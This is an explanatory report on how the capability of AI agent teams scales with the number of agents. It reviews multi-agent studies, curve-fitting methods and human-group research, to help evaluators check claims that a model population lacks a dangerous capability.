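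With the same token budget, the reorganising team's code reached 74% of the speed of expert-written code, and a single agent's code reached 51%. Code from a team with four fixed roles reached 31% according to the paper's detailed comparison, or 55% according to its introduction. If the lower figure is right, an evaluator who tested only the fixed team against a single agent would conclude that adding agents hurts performance. Cao and colleagues ran the fixed team once but reported the better of two runs for the others, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

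An evaluator can test many structures at moderate cost. Thirty-two agents can work as 32 individuals, 16 pairs, eight teams of four, four teams of eight, two teams of 16 or one team of 32. Each arrangement takes 32 agent-runs, so all six take 192. Testing one agent with the whole budget adds the equivalent of another 32. At $20 per agent-run, the total is $4,480 per task, or $13,440 with three repetitions. The same runs also provide scores for smaller sizes, since the results from any two of the teams of four show what eight agents can do when split into teams of four.

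Taking the highest of several averages biases the score upward, because some arrangement will have had lucky runs. If all six arrangements were equally good, the highest average would exceed the true value by about 1.3 standard errors. A single agent has only one arrangement, so its score has no such bias and the curve would be slightly too steep. The evaluator can remove the bias by choosing the arrangement with one set of runs and scoring it with another. Harness development needs similar care, because the curve will be too flat if the evaluator spends weeks improving the harness for four agents and then uses it unchanged for 32.

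### Communication and the budget of each agent

Communication uses up an agent's time and actions, so its benefit depends on how much of both the agent has. Park, Kontonis and colleagues at UC Berkeley and Microsoft Research studied this in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026). Their main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and then clear six to ten levels. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which finished fewer than 1% of its attempts at the 25 public games when working alone. The benchmark is easy for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

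Teams of three finished 4.6% of games, compared with 1.4% for the best of three separate agents. Teams of five finished 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for the best of five. It took a pool of 33 separate agents to match a team of five. These averages depend on a few games, since teams of five never finished 21 of the 25.

Only teams finished LP85, one of those games. Single agents failed in all 64 trials, while teams of five succeeded in 13 of 20, or 65%. The 64 failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a single-agent success rate of up to 4.6%. Even at that rate, at least one of five separate agents would succeed only 21% of the time. An evaluator who had run many single agents could have wrongly concluded that the agents were unable to finish the game, when five of them with a shared folder could.

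The researchers then varied the budget on LP85 and another game, SB26. They measured the budget in actions, meaning moves in the game, and did not count reasoning. A single agent with five times the usual number of actions had the same total as a team of five. On LP85, the single agent's success rate on individual levels peaked at 10%, while the team finished the whole game in 65% of trials. On SB26, the single agent never finished, while the team did so in 15% of trials and the best of five separate agents in about 8%. The difference between the team and the five separate agents is weak evidence that communication helps, because it rests on three successes in 20 team trials and one in 64 solo trials.

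The advantage disappeared when each team member got only a fifth of the usual actions, which gave the whole team as many actions as one ordinary agent. The team never got past the first level of LP85 or the third level of SB26, and it did worse on both games than a single agent with the same total.

The curve for an inability claim should hold the budget per agent constant and let the total grow, because an operator with 10,000 agents could give each of them a full budget. Suppose an evaluator instead fixes the total at five ordinary budgets, so that one agent gets all five, five agents get one each, and 25 agents get a fifth each. Judging by these two games, the team of five would do best and the team of 25 would do very badly, so the curve would peak at about five agents. Matched totals are useful for comparing set-ups at one team size, where they show what caused a gain.

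The comparison changes somewhat when measured in tokens instead of actions. By the end of the runs, teams had used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of separate agents, but matching a team of five with separate agents would have taken 4.9 times as many tokens as the team used. Below about 400,000 output tokens per agent, the separate agents were ahead.

Park and colleagues saw the same slow start on a longer task, in which agents had 96 hours to make a program that recognises handwritten digits as small as possible. Four communicating GPT-5.6 Sol agents trailed four separate ones for about the first hour, but finished with a program of 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best separate agent and 2,461 for the best known human solution.

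### Studies that found little or no gain

Other studies report that teams add little, or that their performance soon peaks as agents are added. Many of these studies use tasks that give agents no way to check an answer. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (May 2026), Li, Gu and colleagues had one to eight agents discuss exam questions without reference material. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything said before, and the first agent then wrote the answer. With Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy on abstract algebra was 60.78% with two agents, peaked at 72.55% with four and fell to 64.71% with eight. The researchers padded the conversations to equal length, so longer text does not explain the fall.

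Each of these scores comes from 17 questions asked three times, and the drop from the peak amounts to four answers out of 51. But the pattern recurred in a more structured debate with Llama-3.1-70B, where accuracy on abstract algebra peaked at 75% with four and five agents and fell to 50% with six. The accuracy of smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, fell as soon as the researchers added agents. All of these agents could only argue about the answer, so a mistake stated confidently could spread among them.

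A Stanford study that also used text-based reasoning compared a single agent with five team designs, testing four models on two benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*. With equal computation, the single agent almost always did at least as well. The researchers attributed this to agents losing information whenever they hand work to one another. Teams did better when the input text was heavily corrupted, because dividing the work helped them filter out the noise.

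The lack of a reliable check may matter in tool-using tasks too. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents often can't tell which of two partial solutions is better, Park and colleagues found that two communicating agents did no better than the best of two separate ones.

Some experiments add roles without adding workers. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (September 2026), Dylan, Brennan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of three, all running Qwen2.5-7B. In the team, a planner set goals, an executor acted and a critic commented when the executor got stuck. An automatic search improved the prompts for both set-ups, using the same total number of model calls for each. On 134 simulated household tasks, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, but the team used 1.8 times as many calls per task. On a shopping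 benchmark, the team scored 0.185 and the single agent 0.245. Both differences in performance could be due to chance.

Nine household tasks were completed only by the team and seven only by the single agent, which is compatible with anything from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 7 from using the team. More importantly, the team tested by Dylan and colleagues still took one action at a time, so it was closer to one worker with two advisers than to three workers. The model also ran without randomness, so repeated solo attempts would have been identical and best of N would have gained nothing. The study is good evidence against adding these roles to a small model, but it has little bearing on what many parallel copies can do.

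Vals AI tested much stronger models in October 2026. A lead agent could use up to five helpers at once to build web applications, and the score was the share of user-interface tests that passed. Each setup built the same 50 applications once.

| Model and reasoning effort | Single agent: score and cost per application | Team: score and cost per application |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6%, $1.22 | 84.9%, $3.07 |
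| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0%, $4.82 | 90.4%, $8.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5%, $4.08 | 91.2%, $9.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8%, $23.77 | 93.2%, $122 |

Only the 7.3-point gain for GPT 6 Sol at medium effort was statistically significant. The other three single agents already scored about 90%, which left their teams little room to improve. Teams reduced the share of failed tests by a third for both GPT 6 Sol at medium effort and Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, but the single Claude agent had fewer failures to begin with, so its team's reduction could be due to chance.

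The budgets in this comparison do not match. A single GPT 6 Sol agent at maximum effort scored higher than the medium-effort team, but it cost 1.6 times as much. Vals AI did not report a best-of-N control, so it is unclear whether the best of two or three separate medium-effort attempts would have matched the team for the same money.

These results are useful to a buyer choosing the cheapest way to build a web application. They are weaker evidence for an inability claim, which must hold even if an operator is willing to pay for many agents. But if the dangerous task offers no way to check intermediate work, the flat curves from exam questions may describe it better than the rising ones from games and program optimisation.

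### Training models to work in teams

The same harness can help one model and hinder another. The company General Reasoning trained Avalon-M1-Mini, a 120-billion-parameter model, to work in organisations. The lead agent hires other copies of the model and gives each its own job description. The agents share files and a message board, and they can read full records of one another's work. During training, they all received the same reward, based on the whole organisation's result. A time limit encouraged them to work in parallel.

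When it could hire up to eight agents, the trained model did better than it did alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and it gained 3.6 points on average across all 16. General Reasoning also tested two models without this training in the same harness. Nemotron 3 Super, which Nvidia trained from the same base model, did worse as an organisation than alone on 12 of the 16 and lost 2.7 points on average. A larger model, Inkling Small, also did worse on 12 and lost 5.2 points. An evaluator who tested only Nemotron would have found that adding agents lowers the score, although a model from the same base can be trained to benefit from them.

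*Avalon-M1* cautions that the two models may have had trouble with the harness rather than with coordination in general. Working alone, both models also performed better in a different harness, OpenCode, than in this one. Either explanation is a problem for an inability claim, because an attacker might overcome the difficulty with a better harness or more training.

Training changed how Avalon's organisations worked. In software-building tasks, lead roles rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. The share of organisations in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. Average scores on the 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% during this training, but that average includes single-agent runs, so it combines better teamwork with better individual work.

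Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI is now also training some of its models alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown described this teamwork as very difficult to train. Team-size curves from older models may therefore underestimate how much newer models gain from larger teams, even if the newer models are no better when working alone.

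The standard inability argument already requires the developer to fine-tune the model on the proxy tasks. If the claim covers teams, the fine-tuning should cover teams too. A developer who trains only single agents brings out the model's best performance at one agent but not at larger team sizes. If the weights are public, someone else can later train the model to work in teams.

A developer who can't afford to train teams could add an allowance for the effect of that training, but there is little evidence for how large it should be. The average effects for Avalon-M1-Mini and Nemotron differ by 6.3 points with up to eight hires, but the two models' training also differed in other ways, and the effect at eight hires is not a reliable estimate of the effect at thousands.

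### Identical and varied agents

Varying the agents can raise a team's score more than adding identical ones. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) compared four kinds of team that made the same number of agent calls. In the first, all agents had the same model and prompt. In the second, the agents had different personas, for example because one was told it was an expert mathematician. In the third, they had different models, and in the fourth, they had different personas and models.

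Two varied agents could match or exceed 16 identical ones. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* explains that identical agents give strongly correlated answers, so each new one adds little evidence, while agents with different models, prompts or tools can supply information the others missed. A claim about copies of one model shouldn't include the benefit of mixing models. But an operator can easily vary the copies' prompts and tools, so an evaluator who leaves them identical will underestimate how much performance improves as agents are added.

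Giving agents different personas may not be enough, because a sceptical agent and a friendly one may well attempt the same proof. Li and colleagues gave their agents different personalities, beliefs and areas of expertise. Removing these differences changed the scores, but performance still peaked and then fell as the team grew.

Park and colleagues required each agent to claim a distinct approach before starting. An agent that later adopted a teammate's approach had to keep at least one meaningful difference. This helped in the digit-recognition task, where one agent's version was 1,993 bytes when the team's best was 1,970. The agent combined part of its version with a teammate's design to reach 1,959 bytes, and the teammate then reduced that to the final 1,957.

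The number of different approaches has to grow with the team. If an evaluator writes eight strategies, a team of eight can use each one once, but a team of 64 has to use each one eight times. Performance may then level off after eight agents because the evaluator ran out of strategies. Asking the model to propose a new approach for every agent avoids that limit, and someone running 10,000 copies could do the same with little extra compute.

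## Fitting a curve to team size

A developer who has tested teams of 1, 2, 4 and 8 agents has no data on 10,000, so a forecast for that size depends heavily on the formula fitted to the results. Many formulas fit small-team results about equally well but make different assumptions about what happens as a team grows. For a very large population, those assumptions can affect the forecast more than the measurements do.

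### Power laws and logistic curves

A power law has the form

Y = a × N^b

where Y is the team's output, a is the output of one agent and b is the scaling exponent. It assumes that every doubling of the team multiplies output by the same factor, 2^b, however large the team already is. With b = 0.5, each doubling adds 41%. (Economists use a similar exponent, λ, for people doing research in parallel.) Taking logarithms gives ln Y = ln a + b ln N, a straight line whose slope an evaluator can estimate by ordinary regression. A power law with a positive exponent never levels off. That may suit a count of software flaws found, but not a success rate, which can't exceed 100%.

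A logistic curve rises slowly at first, then faster, and finally levels off at a ceiling. One way to write it is

Y = F + G / (1 + (N/N₀)^(−s))

where F is the floor, G is the total rise, N₀ is the team size at the midpoint of the rise, and s sets the steepness. If the floor is zero, the curve is close to a power law with exponent s as long as N is far below N₀. If the ceiling is also 100%, the odds of success follow a power law exactly: p/(1 − p) = (N/N₀)^s.

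*Scaling Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Qian, Xie and colleagues, 2025) fitted an equivalent formula to networks of 1 to 64 nodes running GPT-3.5. An agent at each node revised a piece of work, such as a program or a short text, and a critic on each link told the next agent what to improve. Average quality over four benchmarks rose along an S-shaped curve, and most networks leveled off at about a hundred agents.

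The study's largest network had over a thousand agents only because the count includes the critics, one for each link between nodes. A network of 64 nodes with a link between every pair has 2,016 critics, or 2,080 agents in total, while a chain of 64 nodes has 127 agents. Many agents also had to wait for the work they would revise. The plateau is therefore better evidence about how much revision helped GPT-3.5 than about how many parallel workers would help a current model.

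The larger problem with logistic curves is that small teams reveal little about the ceiling. In the compiler example, suppose that teams of 1, 2, 4 and 8 agents correctly build about 3%, 4%, 6% and 8% of the 500 hidden programs. Three curves fit these results almost perfectly:

| Agents | Power law (b = 0.474) | Logistic, ceiling 100% (N₀ = 1,000, s = 0.5) | Logistic, ceiling 30% (N₀ = 45, s = 0.57) |
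|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.0% |
| 8 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 64 | 22.0% | 20.2% | 16.5% |
| 10,000 | 242% | 76% | 29% |

For teams of up to 8 agents, the curves differ by less than one program in 500. At 10,000 agents, the power law predicts an impossible score, so it must fail at some point, but the small-team results don't show where. The two logistic curves predict possible scores, but those scores differ by 47 percentage points.

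### Effective team size

Another approach is to estimate how much independent evidence a team supplies. Bertalanič and Fortuna do this in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, using a formula that survey statisticians apply to samples of people who resemble one another. The derivation takes five steps:

1. Score each agent 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an agent is correct with probability p, its score has variance p(1 − p).
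2. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of any two agents. Their covariance is then ρp(1 − p).
3. The team's average score is the sum of N scores divided by N. Its variance is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N², which simplifies to p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N.
4. The average score of n independent agents has variance p(1 − p)/n.
5. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the effective team size:

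N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

All N agents count in full when ρ = 0, and the team counts as one agent when ρ = 1. When ρ = 0.2, 5 agents count as 2.8, but 10,000 count as only 5.0 because the effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ.

The correlation may itself change as the team grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna model it as ρ = cN^(−β), where c sets its overall level and β sets how quickly it falls. Substituting this into the formula gives

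N_eff = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

The value of β determines which of three regimes a large team is in:

- If β = 0, the correlation stays at c, and the effective size levels off at 1/c.
- If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size approaches N^β/c. It keeps growing, as a power law with exponent β.
- If β is 1 or more, the effective size grows in proportion to N. It approaches N/(1 + c) when β = 1, and N itself when β is larger.

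Results from a small team are a poor guide to the regime. The table uses c = 0.43, which the paper reports for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answering arithmetic word problems. The fitted β there was about 0.25.

| Agents | Effective size if β = 0 | Effective size if β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 | 23 |

Changing β raises the effective size of 5 agents by about a quarter and that of 10,000 agents tenfold. In practice the evaluator also has to estimate c, which makes the two cases harder to tell apart. A curve with c = 0.31 and β = 0 stays within about 4% of the right-hand column at 2, 3 and 5 agents, but at 10,000 agents it gives an effective size of 3.2 instead of 23.

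### Predicting 30 agents from a pilot of five

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* includes a test of how well small pilots predict results for larger teams. Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted several formulas to teams of 2, 3 and 5 agents, then used them to predict the effective size of teams of 7, 10, 15, 20 and 30. The teams answered difficult multiple-choice questions and arithmetic problems. In some runs the agents saw one another's answers, and in others they saw only their own earlier answer or irrelevant text. The table gives the mean error of the predictions.

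| Formula | Free parameters | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B | Teams mixing all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective team size | 2 | 5.5% | 11.9% | 5.8% | 27.4% |
| Effective team size with β = 0 | 1 | 8.3% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 27.4% |
| Power law with an offset | 3 | 32.2% | 40.8% | 31.6% | 38.5% |
| Logistic | 3 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 68.8% | 80.6% |

For copies of a single model, the mean error was at most 12%, compared with at least 31% for the power law and 68% for the logistic curve. This is a success for a pilot of five agents, but the comparison is not quite fair to the alternatives. Each had three parameters to fit to three team sizes, so it could fit the noise in the data as well as the trend. The formula with one parameter did nearly as well as the one with two, which suggests that simplicity accounts for much of the advantage. The logistic curve in this test used N,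 whereas Qian and colleagues used the logarithm of N, so the result doesn't refute their version.

Many of the predictions were also easy, because in seven of the nine Qwen cases β was close to zero and the effective size had little further to rise after five agents. The test therefore contains few cases in which a small positive β keeps the curve rising, which is the case that should worry an evaluator.

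The paper's worked example is inconsistent, so evaluators should use it with care. It lists efficiencies (N_eff/N) of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.65 for 2, 3 and 5 agents, but its reported parameters, c = 0.57 and β = 0.014, give 0.64, 0.47 and 0.31.

The test extrapolated from 5 agents to 30, a factor of 6, whereas going from 30 to a population of 10,000 would be a factor of 333. Bertalanič and Fortuna do not certify the formula above 30 agents, and they advise a new pilot for larger teams. The models in the test had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the agents had no tools and did not divide up a long project. The formula's parameters also do not carry over from one model to another. When the agents debated arithmetic problems, c was 0.57 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.77 for Qwen2.5-32B.

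A more basic limit is that effective team size measures redundancy, not capability. The paper's main version uses entropy to measure how varied a team's answers are. Thirty identical answers count as 1, and 30 different answers count as 30, even if all are wrong. Wrong answers to arithmetic problems scatter over many numbers, so the count keeps rising as agents are added. In the case with c = 0.43 and β = 0.25, the fitted effective size more than tripled between 2 and 30 agents, while the accuracy of the team's vote stayed flat.

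When the formula instead used the correlation between agents' correctness, β for Qwen2.5-7B was close to zero for every task and form of communication. Thirty agents that revised their own arithmetic answers had an effective size of 6.1 when measured by variety. The correlation between their correctness was 0.69, which gives an effective size of 30/(1 + 29 × 0.69) = 1.4.

Even the correctness version can mislead when one success is enough, because it is derived by matching the variance of an average. Suppose agents succeed 0.1% of the time overall, with a correlation of 0.1 because some tasks are easier than others. The formula equates 10,000 agents with 10 independent ones, which would have a 1% chance of at least one success. But if the chance of success varies between tasks according to a beta distribution, a standard model, the 10,000 agents have a 6.2% chance. An evaluator who put the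 effective size into the best-of-N formula would therefore underestimate the chance of a success about sixfold.

### Curves that peak and fall

Coordination costs may eventually outweigh the work that additional agents do. The Universal Scalability Law, a formula that *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (2025) applies to groups of robots, allows for this:

S = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

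Here S is output relative to one agent. The parameter α represents contention, such as agents waiting for the same test server, and κ represents the work of keeping agents consistent with one another, which grows with the number of pairs. Output peaks at N = √((1 − α)/κ) and then falls.

If κ = 0, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with α as the sequential share of the work. It is also the formula for effective team size, with α in place of ρ. A curve that levels off at 20 could therefore mean that 5% of the work is sequential or that the agents' results have a correlation of 0.05. A good fit can't show which explanation is right, but an operator would reorganise the work in the first case and vary the agents in the second.

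A very small κ has a large effect at population scale. With α = 0.05, 8 agents produce 5.7 times as much as one if κ = 0.001, and 5.9 times as much if κ = 0. Ordinary variation between runs could hide that difference. At 10,000 agents, the curve with κ = 0.001 predicts a tenth of one agent's output, while the curve with κ = 0 predicts 20 times one agent's output.

An inability claim shouldn't rely on the falling part of such a curve, because an operator can leave surplus agents idle. In this example, output peaks at 9.0 with 31 agents, so the evaluator should forecast at least 9.0 for all larger populations. Even 9.0 may be too low, since the operator could split the agents into separate teams or improve the harness.

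Whether costs really grow with the number of pairs depends on how the agents communicate. The agents studied by Li and colleagues each read the whole conversation, so total token use grew with the square of the team size. In *Avalon-M1*, by contrast, agents spent 12% of their working time on coordination when the lead could hire one specialist, and 30% when it could hire eight. General Reasoning compared these figures with two simple models, in which n is the number of agents including the lead and c is the share of an agent's time that each communication channel takes:

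- If every agent talks to every other, coordination takes a share c(n − 1) of working time.
- If communication follows a reporting tree, coordination takes an average share of 2c(n − 1)/n, which never exceeds 2c.

The tree model fitted the data well (R² = 0.88, with c = 0.162), while the fully connected model, with c = 0.048, fitted worse than a horizontal line. Under the fully connected model, total productive time would peak at about 11 agents, and at 22 the agents would have no time left for work. Under the tree model, coordination would never take more than 32% of working time, even with 10,000 agents. But the tree model may be too optimistic, because a manager can become overloaded and the largest teams already coordinated slightly more than it predicts. The comparison also depends on counting the use of a shared archive as coordination.

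An apparent peak may also come from measuring something other than capability. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications and found that, for most of them, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, which they treat as the optimum. An agent may use fewer tokens because it has less to do, and the measure includes neither the application's quality nor the build time. The result is useful for planning costs, but it doesn't show that capability peaks at eight agents.

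### Avalon-M1's exponents and the missing coordinator

General Reasoning also fitted power laws to how much code its organisations wrote with one to eight hired specialists. Across 35 kinds of long project in *Avalon-M1*, lines of code grew as N^0.41. In a separate analysis, code grew as N^0.66 on open-ended tasks and as N^0.31 on tasks with a fixed answer or specification.

The paper points out a counting problem with these exponents. N includes the specialists but not the lead agent, which can also write code. Suppose output is exactly proportional to the total number of agents, so that Y = a(N + 1). One specialist and the lead produce 2a, and eight specialists and the lead produce 9a. Output grows 4.5-fold while N grows eightfold, so a power law fitted to N = 1 to 8 has an exponent of about 0.73 instead of 1.

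This small error becomes large at population scale. Going from 8 specialists to 10,000 multiplies N by 1,250, so the fitted curve predicts that output grows by a factor of 1,250^0.73, or about 182. The true factor is 10,001/9, or about 1,111, so the forecast is too low by a factor of about six.

The same correction can be applied to the measured exponents by assuming that the lead produces as much as one specialist. Dividing each exponent by 0.73 gives the approximate exponent for the whole team:

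| Tasks | Exponent, specialists only | Growth from 8 to 10,000 | Exponent, lead included | Growth from 8 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All long projects | 0.41 | 19 times | 0.56 | 51 times |
| Open-ended | 0.66 | 111 times | 0.90 | about 560 times |
| Fixed | 0.31 | 9 times | 0.42 | 20 times |

The right-hand columns are better estimates only if the lead writes as much as a specialist. A lead that only manages would need no correction, and one that wrote most of the code would need a larger one. Counting the lead changes the forecast for 10,000 specialists by a factor of nearly 3, and choosing open-ended instead of fixed tasks changes it by a factor of 12. The published 95% confidence interval for the overall exponent, 0.37 to 0.44, accounts for neither choice, and moving from one end of it to the other changes the forecast by a factor of only 1.6.

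Other exponents in the same data suggest that the pattern can't continue unchanged. Agents read one another's work records at a rate that grew as N^1.87, while their total turns grew only as N^0.80. If both trends continued from 8 specialists to 10,000, reads per turn would rise about 2,000-fold. The agents would have to communicate differently long before that, and their output might then follow a different curve.

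Lines of code are also a rough proxy, since a longer program isn't necessarily better. Because the lead chose how many specialists to hire, within a limit, harder projects may have ended up with larger teams. An evaluator can avoid that problem by assigning team sizes at random.

### How an error in the exponent grows

The effect of a wrong exponent follows directly from the power law. Let R be the extrapolation ratio. The forecast is the output at the largest tested size multiplied by R^b. If the evaluator uses b + δ instead of the true b, the forecast is multiplied by

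R^(b + δ) / R^b = R^δ

For a claim about 10,000 agents, the forecast is wrong by these factors:

| Largest team tested | R | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | Largest δ that keeps the error within a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,250 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.30 |

If δ is negative, the forecast is too low by the same factor, which is the dangerous error when claiming that a population lacks a capability. The table assumes that the power law is correct and that the evaluator knows the exact output at the largest tested size, so real errors will usually be larger.

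### A fitting procedure

An evaluator can reduce these errors, and report the ones that remain, with the following steps:

1. Define N and the outcome before the first run. State whether N includes the coordinator, and record the coordinator's own output separately.
2. Space the team sizes by doublings, for example 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Adding teams of 5, 6 and 7 helps little, because the range from 5 to 8 covers less than one doubling.
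3. Repeat every size on many tasks. For short questions, *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* recommends at least 200 per team size. Few developers could afford 200 long projects, so their intervals will be wider. Results that vary little between repeats are not necessarily reliable, since Li and colleagues found that large teams could become more consistent by failing consistently.
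4. Choose a scale that suits the outcome. Use logarithms for output that has no ceiling and odds for success rates. A score of zero has no logarithm, but the evaluator shouldn't drop it. Small teams have the most zeros, so leaving them out makes small teams look better and the curve too flat. A binomial model, which works with the numbers of successes and failures, can include them.
5. Include an offset where part of the output doesn't come from the N agents. One option is Y = a(N + k)^b, where k is the coordinator's contribution measured in agents. Another is Y = Y₀ + aN^b, where Y₀ is a fixed baseline. Runs in which the coordinator works alone help to estimate either one.
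6. Fit several forms, including at least one that keeps rising and one that levels off. Then leave out the largest team size, refit each form and see how well it predicts the missing result. A form with as many parameters as there are team sizes can't fail to fit, so its fit is not evidence for it.
7. Calculate an interval that covers doubt about the form as well as the data. Resample the tasks at random, with replacement, about 1,000 times, and refit every surviving form each time. Resampling whole tasks matters because agents that work on the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

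For a similar number of agent-runs, testing a wider range of team sizes leaves fewer repeats at each size. Suppose the results of identical teams vary by about 30%. Running teams of 1, 2, 4 and 8 agents 17 times each takes 255 agent-runs and gives the exponent to within about 0.09. Running all seven sizes from 1 to 64 twice each takes 254 agent-runs and gives it to within about 0.13. Because the wider design has a lower extrapolation ratio, the two designs' forecasts for 10,000 agents are about equally precise, with an error of up to a factor of 1.9. The wider design is still better because it covers three more doublings in which the curve might bend.

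The evaluator should report the final interval as the full range of forecasts from the surviving forms, not their average. In the compiler example, one logistic curve predicts that 10,000 agents would build 76% of the programs and the other predicts 29%, for an average of about 52%. If harm becomes possible at 60%, the average appears to support the inability claim, even though one of the two equally good curves contradicts it. Even the full range is incomplete, because no smooth curve of this kind can represent an ability that is absent from small groups and appears suddenly in large ones.

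## Using evidence from human organisations

When several curves fit the small-team results equally well, a developer may look for outside evidence to choose between them. Human groups are an obvious source because researchers have studied them at sizes from two people pulling a rope to cities of millions. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) observes that the social sciences have studied topics such as team size and hierarchy for a century, but that AI researchers have used almost none of this work to study AI reasoning.

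Research on human groups doesn't provide a single scaling curve to apply to AI agents. According to *The Task Space*, a framework for research on teams, it remains unclear exactly when groups do better than people working separately, though the task is a key factor. Penn Engineering's *Are Teams Better Than Individuals at Getting Work Done* describes an experiment in which Duncan Watts and his colleagues changed only the complexity of one task. Groups were more efficient than the best individual when the task was complex, but not when it was simple. Claims that AI agents can't do something usually concern complex tasks, so a curve from a simple human task may understate the gains from adding agents.

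### Rope-pulling and social loafing

In 1913, the French agricultural engineer Max Ringelmann published the best-known experiments on group size. He measured how hard people pulled a rope, alone and in groups. Compared with someone pulling alone, each person pulled with 93% of the force in groups of two, 85% in groups of three and 49% in groups of eight, so eight people together pulled about as hard as four people pulling separately.

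*Avalon-M1* fits a power law to these figures, with an exponent of about 0.65, which predicts that 10,000 people would pull with the force of roughly 400 individuals. A straight line fits better. A line in which each additional person lowers the average pull by 7.3 percentage points matches all three figures to within half a point, but it also predicts that 15 people would produce no force at all. Neither forecast is credible. Ringelmann's groups had at most eight people, so his results, like tests on eight agents, don't establish how output scales in larger groups.

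Later experiments are more useful because they explain why output per person falls. People pulling a rope together may pull at slightly different moments (a loss of coordination) or try less hard (a loss of motivation). In 1974 Alan Ingham and his colleagues blindfolded volunteers and led them to believe others were pulling behind them. The volunteers pulled less hard even though they were alone on the rope, so loss of coordination could not be the whole explanation.

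Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins measured both losses in 1979 by asking people to shout. Volunteers who wrongly believed that five others were shouting with them made 74% as much noise as they did alone, an effect they called social loafing. In real groups of six, the noise per person was only 36% of the solo level. Lost effort therefore accounts for the fall to 74%, and poor coordination, including voices that partly cancel out, accounts for the further fall to 36%, which is 49% of the level that lost effort alone would produce.

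An AI team might lose output to poor coordination but not to social loafing, the drop in effort when people work in a group. Between one person and six, the total noise people made grew as N^0.43 with both losses, and would have grown as N^0.60 with only the coordination loss. At 10,000 people, those exponents give about 50 and 250 times one person's output, so removing social loafing would raise the forecast about fivefold.

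### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks, who had managed development of an IBM operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the project, and experienced staff stop their own work to teach them. Some of the work can't be divided. The number of pairs who may need to talk also grows as n(n − 1)/2, from 28 among 8 people to 499,500 among 1,000.

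Brooks's law is about people who join a project late, so it doesn't imply that a large team is slower than a small one when everyone starts on the first day. Brooks proposed a way to organise larger teams, in which one programmer writes the critical code and the others support that person, as staff support a surgeon.

The organisations in *Avalon-M1* moved towards this structure during training, although they were rewarded only for results. In software projects, the share of opening plans that divided the code by component fell from 71% to 36%, while the share in which one agent owned the code and others tested and reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%. Human experience was a good guide to how these agents would organise themselves, but this does not show that it can also predict how much they would produce.

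### Coordination time in Avalon-M1

In *Avalon-M1*, the share of working time agents spent on coordination rose from 12% with one hire to 30% with eight. Most of the increase came before the fifth hire, since the share was already 26.7% when the lead could hire four. These figures come from 12,852 runs on 15 kinds of software project and six betting simulations. General Reasoning measured working time as the time agents spent generating text and running tools, excluding time spent waiting, and counted every action aimed at other agents or at the organisation as coordination.

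The reporting-tree formula, 2c(n − 1)/n, fits these shares much better than c(n − 1), the formula for a team in which everyone talks to everyone. (Here c is the share of an agent's time that each link to a colleague takes.) The two differ far more at 1,000 agents:

| Agents, including the lead | Measured | Reporting tree (c = 0.162) | Everyone talks to everyone (c = 0.048) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.2% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
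| 9 | 29.1% | 28.7% | 38.4% |
| 1,000 | not tested | 32.4% | 4,795% |

A team of 1,000 agents could not use full communication, because that would take 48 times as much time as each agent has. To limit coordination to half its time, an agent could spend only 1.8 seconds per hour on each colleague.

The tree's forecast of 32% is possible, but it is an average, and managers spend more of their time on links than that. With c = 0.162, an agent with six links spends 97% of its time on them and can't take on a seventh. A tree of 1,000 agents would then need at least six levels, so information from the bottom would pass through at least five hand-offs to reach the top.

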